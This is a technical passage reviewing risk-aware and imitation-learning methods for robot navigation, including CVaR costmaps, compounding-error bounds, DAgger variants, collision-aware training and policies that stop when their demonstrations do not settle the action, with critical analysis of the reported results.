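The vehicle drove a 1.6-kilometre course near Pittsburgh with three settings of ν. A negative ν averages the lowest costs instead of the highest, which makes the vehicle drive less cautiously. The baseline assigned a high cost to anything tall.

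| Costmap | Interventions | Distance driven autonomously | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7 | 1,465 m | 3.21 m/s |
| Learned, bold (ν = −0.9) | 4 | 1,482 m | 3.25 m/s |
| Learned, neutral (ν = 0) | 3 | 1,498 m | 3.29 m/s |
| Learned, cautious (ν = 0.9) | 4 | 1,592 m | 3.14 m/s |

The abstract's figure of 57 per cent fewer interventions is the fall from seven to three with the neutral setting. The test is therefore evidence for learning navigation costs from demonstrations, but not for making those costs cautious. The cautious setting did change the driving, since the vehicle took a longer route around grass about 25 centimetres high, while with the bold setting it cut through taller patches.

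Triest and colleagues counted interventions in a way that may have hidden some benefit of caution. The safety driver stepped in if the vehicle was about to hit something or if it missed a waypoint by more than 4 metres. A vehicle that stayed out of tall grass around a waypoint could therefore trigger an intervention without being in danger. The course also tested familiar hazards more than new ones, since the training drives included tall grass and steep slopes.

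Changing ν had almost no effect on models that computed cost as a weighted sum. In theory, maximum-entropy training leads these models to a single best set of weights, so 16 of them can end up nearly identical. The neural networks reached noticeably different solutions from the same drives, which gave CVaR a range of cost estimates to use.

Nobody still knew how to choose ν, and Triest and colleagues proposed adjusting it during the drive. Running many networks also takes a lot of computation. A later system, *Velociraptor* (Triest, Sivaprakasam and colleagues, 2025), added camera features from large pretrained vision models and learned to produce maps of cost, speed and uncertainty from about forty minutes of expert driving. TravSUITE then used a single network that outputs the whole cost distribution and runs about five times a second on a laptop in the vehicle.

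### Cones, snow and one intervention

The 2026 course was about 1.4 kilometres long and had significant snow cover. It combined trails with open ground, vegetation and man-made obstacles. Triest and colleagues compared four versions of the system:

| Version | Collisions | Interventions | Average speed | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned costs, no CVaR | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s | 7.66 m/s |
| Learned costs with CVaR | 0 | 1 | 4.49 m/s | 7.16 m/s |
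| Hand-designed cost formula | 1 | 1 | 5.23 m/s | 7.72 m/s |
| Small network, no inpainting | 1 | 4 | 4.33 m/s | 6.84 m/s |

The safety operator intervened if a collision seemed imminent or the vehicle stopped making progress. The collision count covers the interventions due to obstacles, so it may include near misses. The version with CVaR had one intervention and no collisions, so the vehicle must have stopped making progress. Stopping is a typical drawback of caution, but it is usually less serious than hitting something.

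The first two rows of the table isolate the effect of CVaR, but they include only two collisions, both in the run without CVaR. If CVaR made no difference and each collision was equally likely to happen in either run, both would happen in that run one time in four. The planner's response to the cones is better evidence because it shows the mechanism working: with CVaR, the cost assigned to the cones rose enough for the planner to choose the grass beside the trail. This shows that the method can work on a real vehicle facing an object absent from its demonstrations, but not how often it will.

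The hand-designed formula, with weights from IRL, also did well. It needed only one intervention and drove 16 per cent faster than the version with CVaR. That intervention was a collision, so the choice between the two depends on how much a collision matters compared with a delay.

Repeated runs on one course are also hard to compare. Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues (2026), in *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control*, found that their off-road vehicle flattened bushes and grass, leaving a faint trail that made later runs faster. Wheel tracks in snow could have a similar effect, in which case the order of the four runs would affect the comparison.

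The abstract claims 80 per cent fewer navigation errors and 5 per cent faster driving for inpainting and risk estimation combined. CVaR alone halved the interventions but made the vehicle 6 per cent slower. The claimed figures fit better if the complete system is compared with the small network that had no inpainting. Interventions then fall from four to one, or by 75 per cent, while average speed rises by 4 per cent and top speed by 5 per cent. Adding collisions to interventions would give a fall from five to one, exactly 80 per cent, but would count every collision twice. This comparison does not isolate inpainting either, since the two versions also differ in network size and input format.

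### Whether an unfamiliar object gets a wide range of costs

If the network had given the cone cell a cost of 1 with certainty, the average of the worst fifth would also have been 1, and the vehicle would have driven through the cones even at its most cautious setting. CVaR helps only when the network spreads its probability over several costs.

Training does not guarantee that the network will predict a wide spread of costs for an unfamiliar object. IRL pushes a cell's cost up or down but provides no target for the spread. The cone cell in the example has a mean cost of 2.8, the same as a cell that is certain to cost 2.8. If the planner uses means during training, the two cells produce the same routes and corrections, so the network cannot learn from the demonstrations which distribution is right.

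A wide distribution is still plausible for something new. An untrained network usually spreads its probability over all the levels, and training then concentrates it at low costs for good ground and high costs for bad. The prediction for an object unlike anything in the recordings may keep some of the original spread. If the 32 levels were equally likely, the mean cost would be 2.5 and the average of the worst fifth about 4.5, which would be high enough to make the vehicle go around the object. This may be what happened with the cones. But the network could also predict a narrow distribution for an unfamiliar object that looks like a familiar one. Triest and colleagues did not measure the spread across a range of unfamiliar objects. They call their uncertainty technique rudimentary and suggest that a more principled one might do better on unfamiliar ground.

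*EVORA* (Cai, Ancha and colleagues, 2023) had already separated two reasons for uncertainty. The first is that two patches of vegetation can look the same but slow a vehicle by different amounts. A network learns this variation as a distribution over *traction*, the ratio of the speed achieved to the speed commanded, and the planner uses the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the traction. The second is that the training data may barely cover some terrain. A second network estimates how common the first network's internal features for a terrain cell were in training, and the planner penalizes cells whose features were too rare. Avoiding such terrain raised the success rate in simulation and reduced interventions on real robots.

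TravSUITE has no such check. But a penalty on everything unfamiliar brings back the pot-of-gold problem from Lavaland. Cai, Queeney and colleagues (2024), in *PIETRA*, replace the penalty with a physical model that takes over where the training data run out:

p = (n₀ × p_physics + n × p_learned) / (n₀ + n)

Here p_physics and p_learned are the two models' distributions for a patch of ground, and n₀ is small and fixed, while n is large for familiar ground and close to zero for unfamiliar ground. With n₀ = 10, for example, the learned model gets 99 per cent of the weight when n is 990, and the physical model gets 99 per cent when n is 0.1.

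The physical model lowers the expected traction on steeper slopes and in taller vegetation, and calculates the vehicle's tilt from the height of the ground under its wheels. A robot trained on flat ground and turf used the model to cross ramps and tall vegetation it had never encountered. This fallback is only as good as its traction rules, which Cai and colleagues wrote for rigid dirt and soft vegetation but not for cones.

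*ProTrav* (Zuo, Prágr and colleagues, 2026) gets the spread in costs from the sensor readings instead of from a network's training. Its software generates many possible ground surfaces that fit the laser readings and calculates a cost for each from its slope, roughness and steps. Where readings are missing, as inside a ditch, the surfaces differ and so do their costs. Averaging the surfaces before calculating the cost would smooth the ditch into flat ground. The planner uses the mean cost plus 1.645 standard deviations, which would give the cone cell in the example a cost of 8.7.

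In simulation, this method reached the goal in more than 90 per cent of runs, compared with fewer than 40 per cent for a baseline. However, the method learns nothing from demonstrations, and its costs depend only on shape. It widens the range of costs where the ground is poorly seen, but it would treat a clearly visible cone as a step in the ground. Such methods are well known for mistaking tall grass that a vehicle could easily push through for an obstacle, an error that learned costs are meant to avoid.

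### A slower vehicle becomes bolder

TravSUITE's answer to the question of how to choose ν is a rule based on speed. At each step, the software changes ν as follows:

- below 2 m/s, it lowers ν by 0.02
- above 5 m/s, it raises ν by 0.02
- between these speeds, it leaves ν unchanged

The value of ν always stays between 0 and 0.8. Triest and colleagues wanted the vehicle to be careful when moving fast and to accept more risk when making little progress. Without such a rule, a cautious planner can reject every way forward as too risky and leave the vehicle where it is. On the snow course, ν stayed at 0.8 most of the way and fell to between 0.2 and 0.5 in a few areas of denser vegetation.

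However, a vehicle may be slow because the ground ahead is dangerous. Suppose it brakes in front of the cones from the earlier example, with ν at 0.8. After 36 steps below 2 m/s, ν has fallen to 0.08 and the cone cell has a slightly lower cost than the grass. This takes around seven seconds if the software applies the rule to each new map, about five times a second. The vehicle then drives through the cones, even though it has no new information about them.

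The vehicle can also remain bold after the delay ends, because once ν has fallen, it does not rise again until the vehicle exceeds 5 m/s. The average speed on the snow course was 4.49 m/s. A vehicle that had just driven through harmless bushes could therefore meet the next unfamiliar object at almost 5 m/s with ν still low.

The rule can reasonably be defended because slow collisions do less damage. At 2 m/s the vehicle has less than a tenth of the kinetic energy it has at 7.16 m/s, its top speed with CVaR. Gibson and colleagues also reduce the penalty for hitting an obstacle as speed falls. This makes sense for a plastic cone, but the vehicle should be cautious near a person or the edge of a drop at any speed. Lowering ν only on familiar ground might be an improvement, though it would require something like the separate check in EVORA.

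In the system that Gibson and colleagues built, a network trained on recorded driving predicts where the vehicle will go and how far it might stray from that path. The planner tries to keep the likely positions away from obstacles for the next five seconds, long enough to stop from full speed. It treats any space with too few sensor readings as a lethal obstacle. When a gap is narrow, the range of likely positions fits through only at low speed, so the vehicle slows down.

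In one case, the vehicle passed between a tree and a ditch about 1.2 metres deep. An earlier version without this kind of planning had relied on rule-based speed limits and rolled into the ditch. The newer system might not handle the cones better, because an object with plenty of sensor readings does not count as unknown space, even if no training drive contained it.

Gibson and colleagues also measured how much caution slows the vehicle. They drove the same trails twice and halved the predicted uncertainty for the second run. Average speed rose from 9.5 to 10.75 m/s on a 1.92-kilometre stretch and from 10.3 to 11 m/s on another of about one kilometre. Even with the larger uncertainty, the vehicle reached its speed limiter where the trail was wide and the view clear. It lost time mainly where the trail was narrow or the sensors could not see far enough ahead. Both runs followed clear trails,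 so they do not measure how many collisions the extra caution would prevent.

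## An indoor robot trained on successful runs alone

A robot can also fail around familiar obstacles. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a small wheeled robot that crosses cluttered rooms without a map. Its inputs are laser scans, its own speed, and the distance and direction of the goal. Obstacles appear in every demonstration, but successful runs keep clear of them, so the recordings rarely include a robot a few centimetres from a table leg. If the robot's mistakes bring it that close, its policy has few, if any, examples to follow.

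In simulation, a robot trained by behaviour cloning on successful runs collided in 13.1 per cent of tests. Mixing recorded collisions into the training data raised the rate to 14.8 per cent. When Wang and colleagues used the collisions to estimate how good a situation was, but not as actions to copy, the rate fell to 10.9 per cent.

### How copying errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of copying errors can grow with the square of the number of steps. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, explain this with a short calculation. Suppose a task has T steps, and at each step the policy has a probability ε of choosing a wrong action in a state the expert would visit. Suppose also that after one mistake the robot is lost, and all its later actions are wrong. A mistake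 at step 1 then spoils T steps, a mistake at step 2 spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong actions is at most

εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε = εT(T + 1)/2

A task twice as long has twice as many chances for a first mistake, and each mistake spoils about twice as many steps on average. The bound usually appears in a slightly looser form:

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Here J is the expected total cost of a run, with each step costing between 0 and 1.

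With an error rate of 1 per cent over 100 steps, T²ε is 100, so the bound does not rule out failure at every step. The sum above gives 50.5. For a robot that never recovers, the exact expected number of failed steps is 37.2, which is lower because mistakes after the first in a run add no further failed steps.

| Steps | Expected mistakes if the robot recovers at once | Expected mistakes if it never recovers |
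|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 37.2 |

Going from 10 steps to 20 almost quadruples the mistakes in the last column. The growth slows in longer tasks because a run of T steps cannot contain more than T mistakes.

Errors can also compound when recovery is possible. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen whose formula matches a process in which a second mistake cancels the first. With a 1 per cent error rate over 100 steps, the formula still gives 28.7 mistakes.

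### Asking the expert about the learner's states

Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger, the remedy mentioned earlier. The expert drives in the first round. In later rounds, the learner drives and the expert labels the states the learner reaches. The software retrains the policy after each round and, at the end, keeps the version that performs best in validation.

The expert can also take control part of the time in early rounds, when a poor policy would otherwise visit many irrelevant states. Ross and colleagues found that giving the learner full control after the first round often worked best.

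Their guarantee for a policy with error rate ε on its own states is

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the run if the expert takes over afterwards. To derive this, imagine that the learner drives the first t steps and the expert drives the rest. Letting the learner drive one step more changes the cost only if its action at that step is wrong. The probability of this is ε on average, and the extra cost is at most u. Going from a run driven entirely by the expert to one driven entirely by the learner takes T such changes, so the total extra cost is at most uTε.

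If the expert can always recover from a mistake with an added loss of 5, u is 5, and the bound for 100 steps at a 1 per cent error rate is also 5. If a mistake can ruin the whole run, as a collision can, u can be as high as 100, and the bound is 100 again. DAgger's guarantee is therefore most useful while a drifting robot still has room to steer back. An error rate of 1 per cent may also be harder to reach on the learner's states than on the expert's, because the learner gets into more awkward positions.

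Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, asking the expert questions does not remove the quadratic growth. Their hard examples contain states that the learner never reached in training and cannot recover from. They note that practical tasks often have more helpful structure.

Labelling is also awkward for a person, who has to give steering commands without feeling their effect on the robot. HG-DAgger, a human-gated variant of DAgger, lets the person watch the robot and take over when it gets into trouble. The corrections become new training data. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) uses this method to study compounding errors. The person can drive more naturally, but has to notice the trouble in time.

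### When errors stop compounding and when they grow faster

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the loss from behaviour cloning need not grow with the length of the task at all, under these conditions:

- Training minimises the logarithmic loss, the sum of log(1/π(a | s)) over the recorded actions, instead of counting wrong actions.
- The expert always takes the same action in the same state, and the learner's set of possible policies includes the expert's.
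- The policy uses the same parameters at every step.
- The total reward for a run has a fixed limit, R, however many steps the run takes.

With n demonstrations, the expected loss of reward is then at most

8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The number of steps does not appear.

The proof considers whole runs instead of single steps. The learner and the expert visit the same states until they first disagree, so the probability that a run contains a disagreement is the same whichever is driving. An error rate measured on the expert's runs therefore also applies to the learner's. A run loses at most R if it contains a disagreement and nothing otherwise.

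The earlier calculation still holds for a fixed error rate per step. At 1 per cent per step, the probability that a run contains a mistake rises from 10 per cent over 10 steps to 63 per cent over 100. Foster and colleagues instead fix the number of demonstrations and show that the probability of a mistake anywhere in a run then has an upper limit that does not depend on the run's length.

Relaxing the last two conditions brings the growth back:

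| Reward | Same parameters at every step | Separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit for the whole run | no growth | linear |
| Up to 1 at every step | linear | quadratic |

Most robot policies share their parameters across steps, which is the more favourable case. The condition on the expert is harder to meet, because people do not always steer the same way in the same place. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that if the recorded actions are a corrupted version of what the expert intended, the difficulty of learning from recordings alone grows exponentially with task length, and that asking the expert during the learner's own runs avoids this.

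The learner may also be unable to reproduce the expert because it has less information. In *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), simulated robots learned tasks of 50 to 450 steps from experts with access to the full state. The loss per step rose strongly with task length for behaviour cloning and less for DAgger. Earlier experiments found little such growth when the learner could represent the expert, which suggests that a mismatch between learner and expert may matter more than a shortage of data.

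#### Steering angles are harder to copy than discrete moves

The proof by Foster and colleagues depends on the learner matching the expert exactly. This is possible for moves in a board game, but a predicted steering angle will almost always be slightly off, so in nearly every run the learner differs from the expert from the first step.

For example, an expert might drive down the middle of a corridor and, when pushed aside, shrink the deviation by 10 per cent at each step. If all the recordings stay exactly on the centre line, a cloned policy can match them perfectly and still steer slightly away from the line when it is off it. If the policy increases the deviation by 10 per cent per step, a 1-centimetre error grows to 1.17 metres after 50 steps.

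Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that such exponential growth can occur even in a system that would settle down on its own after a disturbance. Their result covers every algorithm that learns only from the expert's recordings and produces a smooth, deterministic policy. In a simulation they designed to be difficult, taking random actions or doing nothing caused larger errors at first than the learned policies did, but smaller errors in the end.

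Simchowitz and colleagues also identify ways to avoid this failure. Behaviour cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, because the recordings then include corrections. Policies that commit to several actions at once did better in the simulation, as did diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also recommends committing to several actions at once and collecting more varied data. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system itself is unstable, changing the algorithm or the type of policy is not enough in general, so the learner needs better data or a chance to interact.

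### Collisions as training data

Wang and colleagues added failed runs to the data. They let an already trained navigation policy drive around a simulated room 10 metres square and sorted its runs by outcome. They collected 200,000 samples, each covering a fifth of a second, with nine from successful runs for every one from a run that ended in a collision.

Their method builds on implicit Q-learning, an algorithm that learns from a fixed set of recordings and their rewards. The robot receives a reward for reaching the goal, a penalty for colliding and a small reward for getting closer to the goal. One network estimates the Q-value of each action, Q(s, a), and another estimates the value of each state, V(s). Training moves each Q-value towards

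r + γV(s′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount. The penalty for a collision therefore lowers the value of the step before it, then of the step before that.

The policy learns by weighted behaviour cloning. It copies each recorded action with the weight

exp(β × [Q(s, a) − V(s)])

so actions that turned out better than usual for their state count for more. Wang and colleagues set β to 1.

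#### Why naive mixing hurts

Training all the networks on all the data is the simplest way to include collisions, but the policy then also copies the actions that led to crashes, because every action gets a weight above zero in its training. An action whose value is 1 below its state's value still gets a weight of 0.37.

The problem can be worse close to an obstacle. The network learns V(s) from the recorded actions in similar states. If almost every recording from a spot ends in a crash, V is low there, and so is Q for the recorded actions. Their difference is close to zero, which gives the crash actions a weight close to 1, so the policy copies them almost at full strength.

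Wang and colleagues avoid this by training the value networks on both successful and unsuccessful runs, and the policy only on successful ones. They also reduce the share of collision samples in the value networks' training batches to 1.5 per cent to keep the robot from becoming too cautious.

The collisions still affect the policy through the weights. Suppose one successful run passes a table at a distance and another almost touches it. Recorded crashes near the table lower the value of the states beside it, so training gives more weight to the wider path. However, only the policy network drives the robot after training, and it has no action to copy in a state that no successful run visited. The method should therefore mainly help the robot avoid tight spots, and help less with escaping them.

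Excluding failed runs also discards their good actions, since a robot may drive sensibly for half a minute before it crashes. Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, keep imperfect demonstrations and weight each action by d/(1 − d), where d is the estimated probability that it came from the expert. An action with d = 0.9 gets a weight of 9, and one with d = 0.1 gets 0.11. Their method also updates the policy during use, but only when it detects a shift. They tested it on simulated robot control tasks, not navigation, and the weights measure resemblance to an expert rather than safety.

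### Ten fewer collisions in 450 runs

Wang and colleagues tested each policy in the training room and in two new rooms. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision, with the spread between trials.

| Method | Training room | Second room | Hardest room | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.3 ± 1.9 | 3.3 ± 2.5 | 30.7 ± 6.6 | 13.1 ± 3.7 |
| Q-learning, naive mixing | 7.2 ± 2.7 | 4.8 ± 2.0 | 32.4 ± 4.3 | 14.8 ± 3.0 |
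| Q-learning, successes only | 6.0 ± 3.4 | 3.6 ± 2.1 | 27.4 ± 2.7 | 12.3 ± 2.7 |
| Q-learning, collisions for value only | 4.7 ± 0.9 | 2.7 ± 1.9 | 25.3 ± 1.9 | 10.9 ± 1.6 |

The method in the last row has the lowest collision rate in every room, and its overall success rate is 85.3 per cent, compared with 82.2 for behaviour cloning. Merely stopping more often would not have both reduced collisions and increased success.

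But the differences are small compared with the spread. Wang and colleagues describe three trials of 50 tasks in each of three rooms, or 450 runs per method. Behaviour cloning's 13.1 per cent is then 59 collisions, and the new method's 10.9 per cent is 49. In the hardest room, the counts are 46 and 38 out of 150. If the runs were independent, both differences would be about one standard error, which chance could easily produce. The percentages for naive mixing fit 250 runs per room, and those for successes only fit 500, rather than the 150 described, so the comparison may be less even than it appears.

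The successes-only row also shows that the collision data explains only part of the improvement. In the hardest room, the new method beats behaviour cloning by 5.3 points. Q-learning without collision data accounts for 3.3 of them, and adding the collisions accounts for the other 2. Overall, the gain over behaviour cloning is 0.8 points without collision data and 1.4 with it. The comparison with naive mixing changes both the data the policy copies and the share of collisions in the value networks' batches, so it does not show which matters more.

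Wang and colleagues also tested the policies on a wheeled robot and a four-legged one in real rooms. Only the robots using the new method reached their goals without colliding or getting stuck, and the four-legged robot also avoided a pedestrian who suddenly appeared. The trials are reported as drawn paths and videos, without counts, so they show that the policy can transfer to real robots but not how often it fails on them.

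#### A known penalty and a machine demonstrator

The method's designers specify that collisions are bad, so it only has to learn which situations lead to them. The robots facing mud and lava had a harder task because they had to infer the penalty themselves.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints*, study an intermediate case, where the learner knows the reward for the task but not the safety rules. A network estimates the probability that a state belongs among the demonstrated ones, and the learner uses the logarithm of that probability as a safety reward, so a probability of 0.5 gives −0.7 and 0.01 gives −4.6. The method also lowers the value of unfamiliar states towards that of the nearest demonstrated state. It needs no recorded failures, but it treats unfamiliarity as a sign of danger, so it can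 penalise harmless places, as the worst-case planner did in Lavaland.

The demonstrator in Wang and colleagues' experiment was also a trained policy, not a person. Its behaviour was probably more consistent than a person's, which makes it easier to copy. No run could last more than 200 steps, so 20,000 collision samples require at least 100 crashes. The policy could supply these with little effort in a simulator, but few people would crash a real robot a hundred times to teach it. Human demonstrators would also tend to crash in different places from the policy that learns from them.

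### Training on the learner's own states

*NavOL* (Wei, Gu and Zhang, 2026) addresses the lack of examples near obstacles more directly, with a version of DAgger that needs no human expert. A camera-based policy drives through simulated rooms, and at every step a route planner with the complete map computes the best path from the robot's current position. The policy learns to predict that path from the camera images, so it doesn't need the map after training. If the robot drifts close to a table in simulation, the planner provides a path away from it, which the collision data could not do.

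The simulation runs 256 robots in parallel. The policy chooses 80 per cent of the actions and the planner chooses the rest. Unlike the original DAgger, the software discards old data after each round. Training in 50 scenes took two days on eight graphics processors.

Wei and colleagues started from NavDP, an existing policy trained on recorded routes. On eight new scenes with 100 tasks each, the extra training raised its success rate from 42.2 to 69.0 per cent. In one of those scenes, however, success fell from 87 to 55 per cent. On a real four-legged robot, successes rose from 8 to 25 out of 30 trials. On an earlier set of tests, the average success rate rose only from 77.8 to 80.4 per cent. Wei and colleagues attribute the small gain partly to starting positions in those tests from which the robot immediately falls or collides.

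These gains are much larger than those from collision data, but the two experiments measure different things. In NavOL, a run fails if the robot does not reach the goal or gets stuck after a collision, and there is no separate collision rate. Wei and colleagues do not compare their method with the same amount of extra training on the planner's own routes, so part of the improvement could come from the additional training. Training in a single scene still raised success to 57.8 per cent, so the variety of scenes explains only part of the improvement.

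When the policy did all the driving, success was 43.9 per cent and the benefit almost disappeared. Wei and colleagues explain that the policy then often reached states where it was hard to learn anything useful. Ross and colleagues, however, found that the learner should usually drive alone after the first round. The results may differ because Ross and colleagues kept all the earlier data, including the expert's first drives.

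Wei and colleagues move the planner's paths away from obstacles before the policy copies them. Without this step, the robot skimmed past obstacles and got stuck near corners more often, and its success rate fell to 64.2 per cent. The planner's complete map can also cause problems, because the best path may depend on a wall or an opening that the robot's camera cannot capture. The policy then has to copy a decision without the information it was based on, as in the experiments with better-informed experts.

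### Combining self-caused and environmental shift

NavOL prepares a robot for its own errors, but wind or a slippery floor can also push it off course. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) treats these two sources of shift together, using a simulated drone that learns to fly in a circle.

To limit the drone's own errors, the policy learns both the expert's action in each state and that action's derivative, which describes how the expert would change the action after a small deviation. In the corridor example, the derivative distinguishes a policy that steers back to the centre line from one that steers away, even if every recording stays exactly on the line.

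A separate controller limits outside disturbances by predicting the drone's motion, comparing the prediction with the measured motion and adding a correction. Some disturbance remains, so training also prepares the policy for states near the expert's path. It considers every distribution of states within a distance ρ of each recorded state, finds the one where the policy matches the expert worst, and reduces the error there. The recordings contain no expert actions for these nearby states, so the software estimates those actions from the derivatives.

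A final term in the training objective penalises actions that could take the drone past a safety boundary. It uses the conditional value at risk of crossing the boundary, under the worst distribution within ρ. For straight walls this amounts to keeping a margin of

ρ × √(number of walls / accepted risk)

With two walls, an accepted risk of 5 per cent and ρ equal to 1 centimetre, the margin is 6.3 centimetres. Halving the accepted risk increases the margin to 8.9 centimetres.

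The expert's circle touched the boundaries of the safe area, so even a perfect copy left no margin for error. The policy without the safety term crossed those boundaries, with or without the correcting controller. The full method followed the circle where there was room and cut inside it near the boundaries. Copying the expert more accurately could not have produced this behaviour, because the expert flew in calmer conditions.

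Aboudonia and Hovakimyan plot the flight paths but do not report collision rates. They chose ρ by experiment, although the safety margin depends directly on it, and they gave the software the positions of the boundaries. The expert was a computer program whose derivatives they could calculate. A person could not supply these derivatives, but could demonstrate recoveries from small pushes, and the software could estimate the derivatives from those demonstrations.

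## A policy that stops when its demonstrations do not settle the action

A cloned policy produces an action in every state, including states its demonstrations don't cover. A policy capable of *abstention* can instead stop or hand over control. The driving ensemble described earlier could request an expert's help when its models disagreed, but there was no guarantee that it would do so in time. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) prove a guarantee for policies that may stop partway through a run.

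### Why more training data is not enough

Further drives on a map without water could not settle the reward weight for water, and they cannot settle how a policy should act there either. Two candidate policies might both choose the expert's action everywhere on a dry site, yet at a flooded path one drives in and the other turns back. More drives on the dry site cannot show which policy is right.

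Goel and colleagues make the same argument in general terms. If the expert visits entirely different states in the new environment, even unlimited demonstrations from the old one do not determine the right actions there. Other methods avoid this problem by assuming, for instance, that reward weights carry over from one environment to the next. Goel and colleagues assume nothing about how differently the new environment responds to actions, so their policy has to be able to stop.

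The method also needs recordings of the same expert in the new environment, containing the states but not the actions. The paper's example is dashcam footage from another city, which shows where good drivers went but not their steering commands.

### Two aims for a policy that may stop

The software has to produce a policy and a stopping rule, which decides before each action whether the run should continue. Goel and colleagues set two aims:

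- *Completeness*: in the training environment, the probability that the policy stops at any point in a run is at most ε.
- *Soundness*: in the new environment, the policy's expected cost before stopping is at most ε higher than the expert's would be under the same stopping rule.

Either aim is trivial to meet alone, since a robot can be perfectly sound by never moving or perfectly complete by never stopping. Even together, they don't limit how often the robot stops in the new environment. If every route there is flooded, a robot can stop on every run and still meet both.

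### One policy drives and others check it

The algorithm, SeqRejectron, is simplest when the expert always takes the same action in the same state:

1. Keep every candidate policy that matches the expert's action at every step of every demonstration.
2. Choose any one of these survivors to drive the robot. This is the *base policy*.
3. Use the recordings from the new environment to choose a small set of survivors as *validators*.
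4. Before each action, compare the base policy's choice with the validators' choices. Continue while they all agree, and stop at the first state where one disagrees.

Goel and colleagues assume that the expert's own policy is one of the candidates. It matches the demonstrations, so it always survives the first step. If every survivor were a validator, the expert's policy would be one too, and the robot would always stop before doing anything the expert would not do.

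However, such a robot might hardly move. Among a million candidates, one may well fit every demonstration and still turn left for no reason in a slightly unfamiliar corridor. Every extra validator can cause needless stops, so the algorithm needs a small set of validators that still stops the robot in time.

### Why a few validators are enough

The software has a record of the states the expert visited in the new environment, so it can work out what each survivor would have done there. Suppose there are two recordings, and three survivors besides the base policy. The table gives the step at which each survivor's action first differs from the base policy's.

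| Survivor | Recording 1 | Recording 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | step 12 | never |
| B | step 30 | step 8 |
| C | step 15 | step 20 |

With A and B as validators, the robot stops at step 12 on the first recording and step 8 on the second. C is not needed as a third validator because, even if C is the expert's policy, the robot stops before the base policy departs from it.

The general proof uses the symmetry among 21 policies drawn at random from the survivors, in the same way each time. One stands in for the expert and the other 20 are validators. On a given recording, the validators stop too late only if the stand-in disagrees with the base policy before any validator does. Each of the 21 is equally likely to be the earliest, so the probability of this is at most 1/21, or just under 5 per cent. This bound does not depend on the number of survivors or the length of the run.

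The expert's policy is not drawn at random, so Goel and colleagues turn the problem into a game. One player picks the survivor that will cause the most late stops, and the other picks the validators. If the first player announces how often it will pick each survivor, the second can draw 20 validators with the same probabilities and keep late stops below 5 per cent. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that a single way of drawing validators achieves the same limit against every survivor, including the expert's policy. The software approximates this way of drawing validators by playing the game for many rounds.

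The 5 per cent is an average over possible sets of validators, so a particular set could do worse. The probability that a set stops too late on more than 10 per cent of the recordings is at most one half. The algorithm therefore draws seven sets and uses them all, for a total of at most 140 validators. The probability that all seven sets exceed the 10 per cent level is at most 1 in 128.

### What the guarantee costs in data

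The main theorem covers m demonstrations, n recordings from the new environment and |Π| candidate policies. With probability at least 1 − δ,

stopping rate in training ≤ Z / m

extra cost in the new environment ≤ C × (η + √(2ηZ/n) + 3Z/n)

where

Z = (⌈log₂(5/δ)⌉ × ⌈2/η⌉ + 1) × log |Π| + log(5/δ)

Here C is the highest possible cost of a run, η is a tolerance that the designer chooses, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The second bound leaves out a small term for solving the game only approximately. The number of steps does not appear, under the same conditions as in the earlier bound for behaviour cloning.

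With a million candidates, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the bracket in Z is 7 × 20 + 1 = 141, which counts the base policy and its 140 validators. The logarithm of a million is 13.8, so Z is about 1,953. Guaranteeing a stopping rate of at most 5 per cent takes 1,953 / 0.05, or about 39,000 demonstrations.

So many demonstrations are necessary because a bad group of policies can match the expert in all of them by luck. If some member of a group of 141 departs from the expert in more than 5 per cent of runs, the probability that 39,000 demonstrations contain no such departure is below e⁻¹⁹⁵³. A million candidates can form about e¹⁹⁴⁸ groups of this size. Multiplying this number by the probability for one group shows that the chance of any bad group matching all the demonstrations is at most about 1 per cent.

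The second bound is weaker. The base policy and the expert produce identical runs until the policy departs from the expert, so extra cost arises only if the robot stops too late. With 39,000 recordings from the new environment, the bound on that cost is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.15, or 35 per cent of the maximum. If a run costs 1 when it ends in a collision and 0 otherwise, this allows up to 35 extra collisions in every 100 runs. Reducing the bound to 5 per cent, with a tolerance of 0.02, requires about 1.9 million recordings and 194,000 demonstrations.

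For comparison, Foster and colleagues proved a bound for behaviour cloning that assumes the environment does not change. With the same candidates and confidence, this bound requires about 2,800 demonstrations for a loss of 5 per cent.

A million candidates is also a small number, since twenty on-off settings produce that many. A neural network with a million 16-bit weights can be set in 2 to the power of 16 million ways, for which the formula gives about 31 billion demonstrations. Goel and colleagues prove that their rate is close to the best possible in general, so a better proof would not lower the requirement much. Fewer demonstrations could be enough if the designer knew more about the policies or the shift.

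#### A robot with few demonstrations

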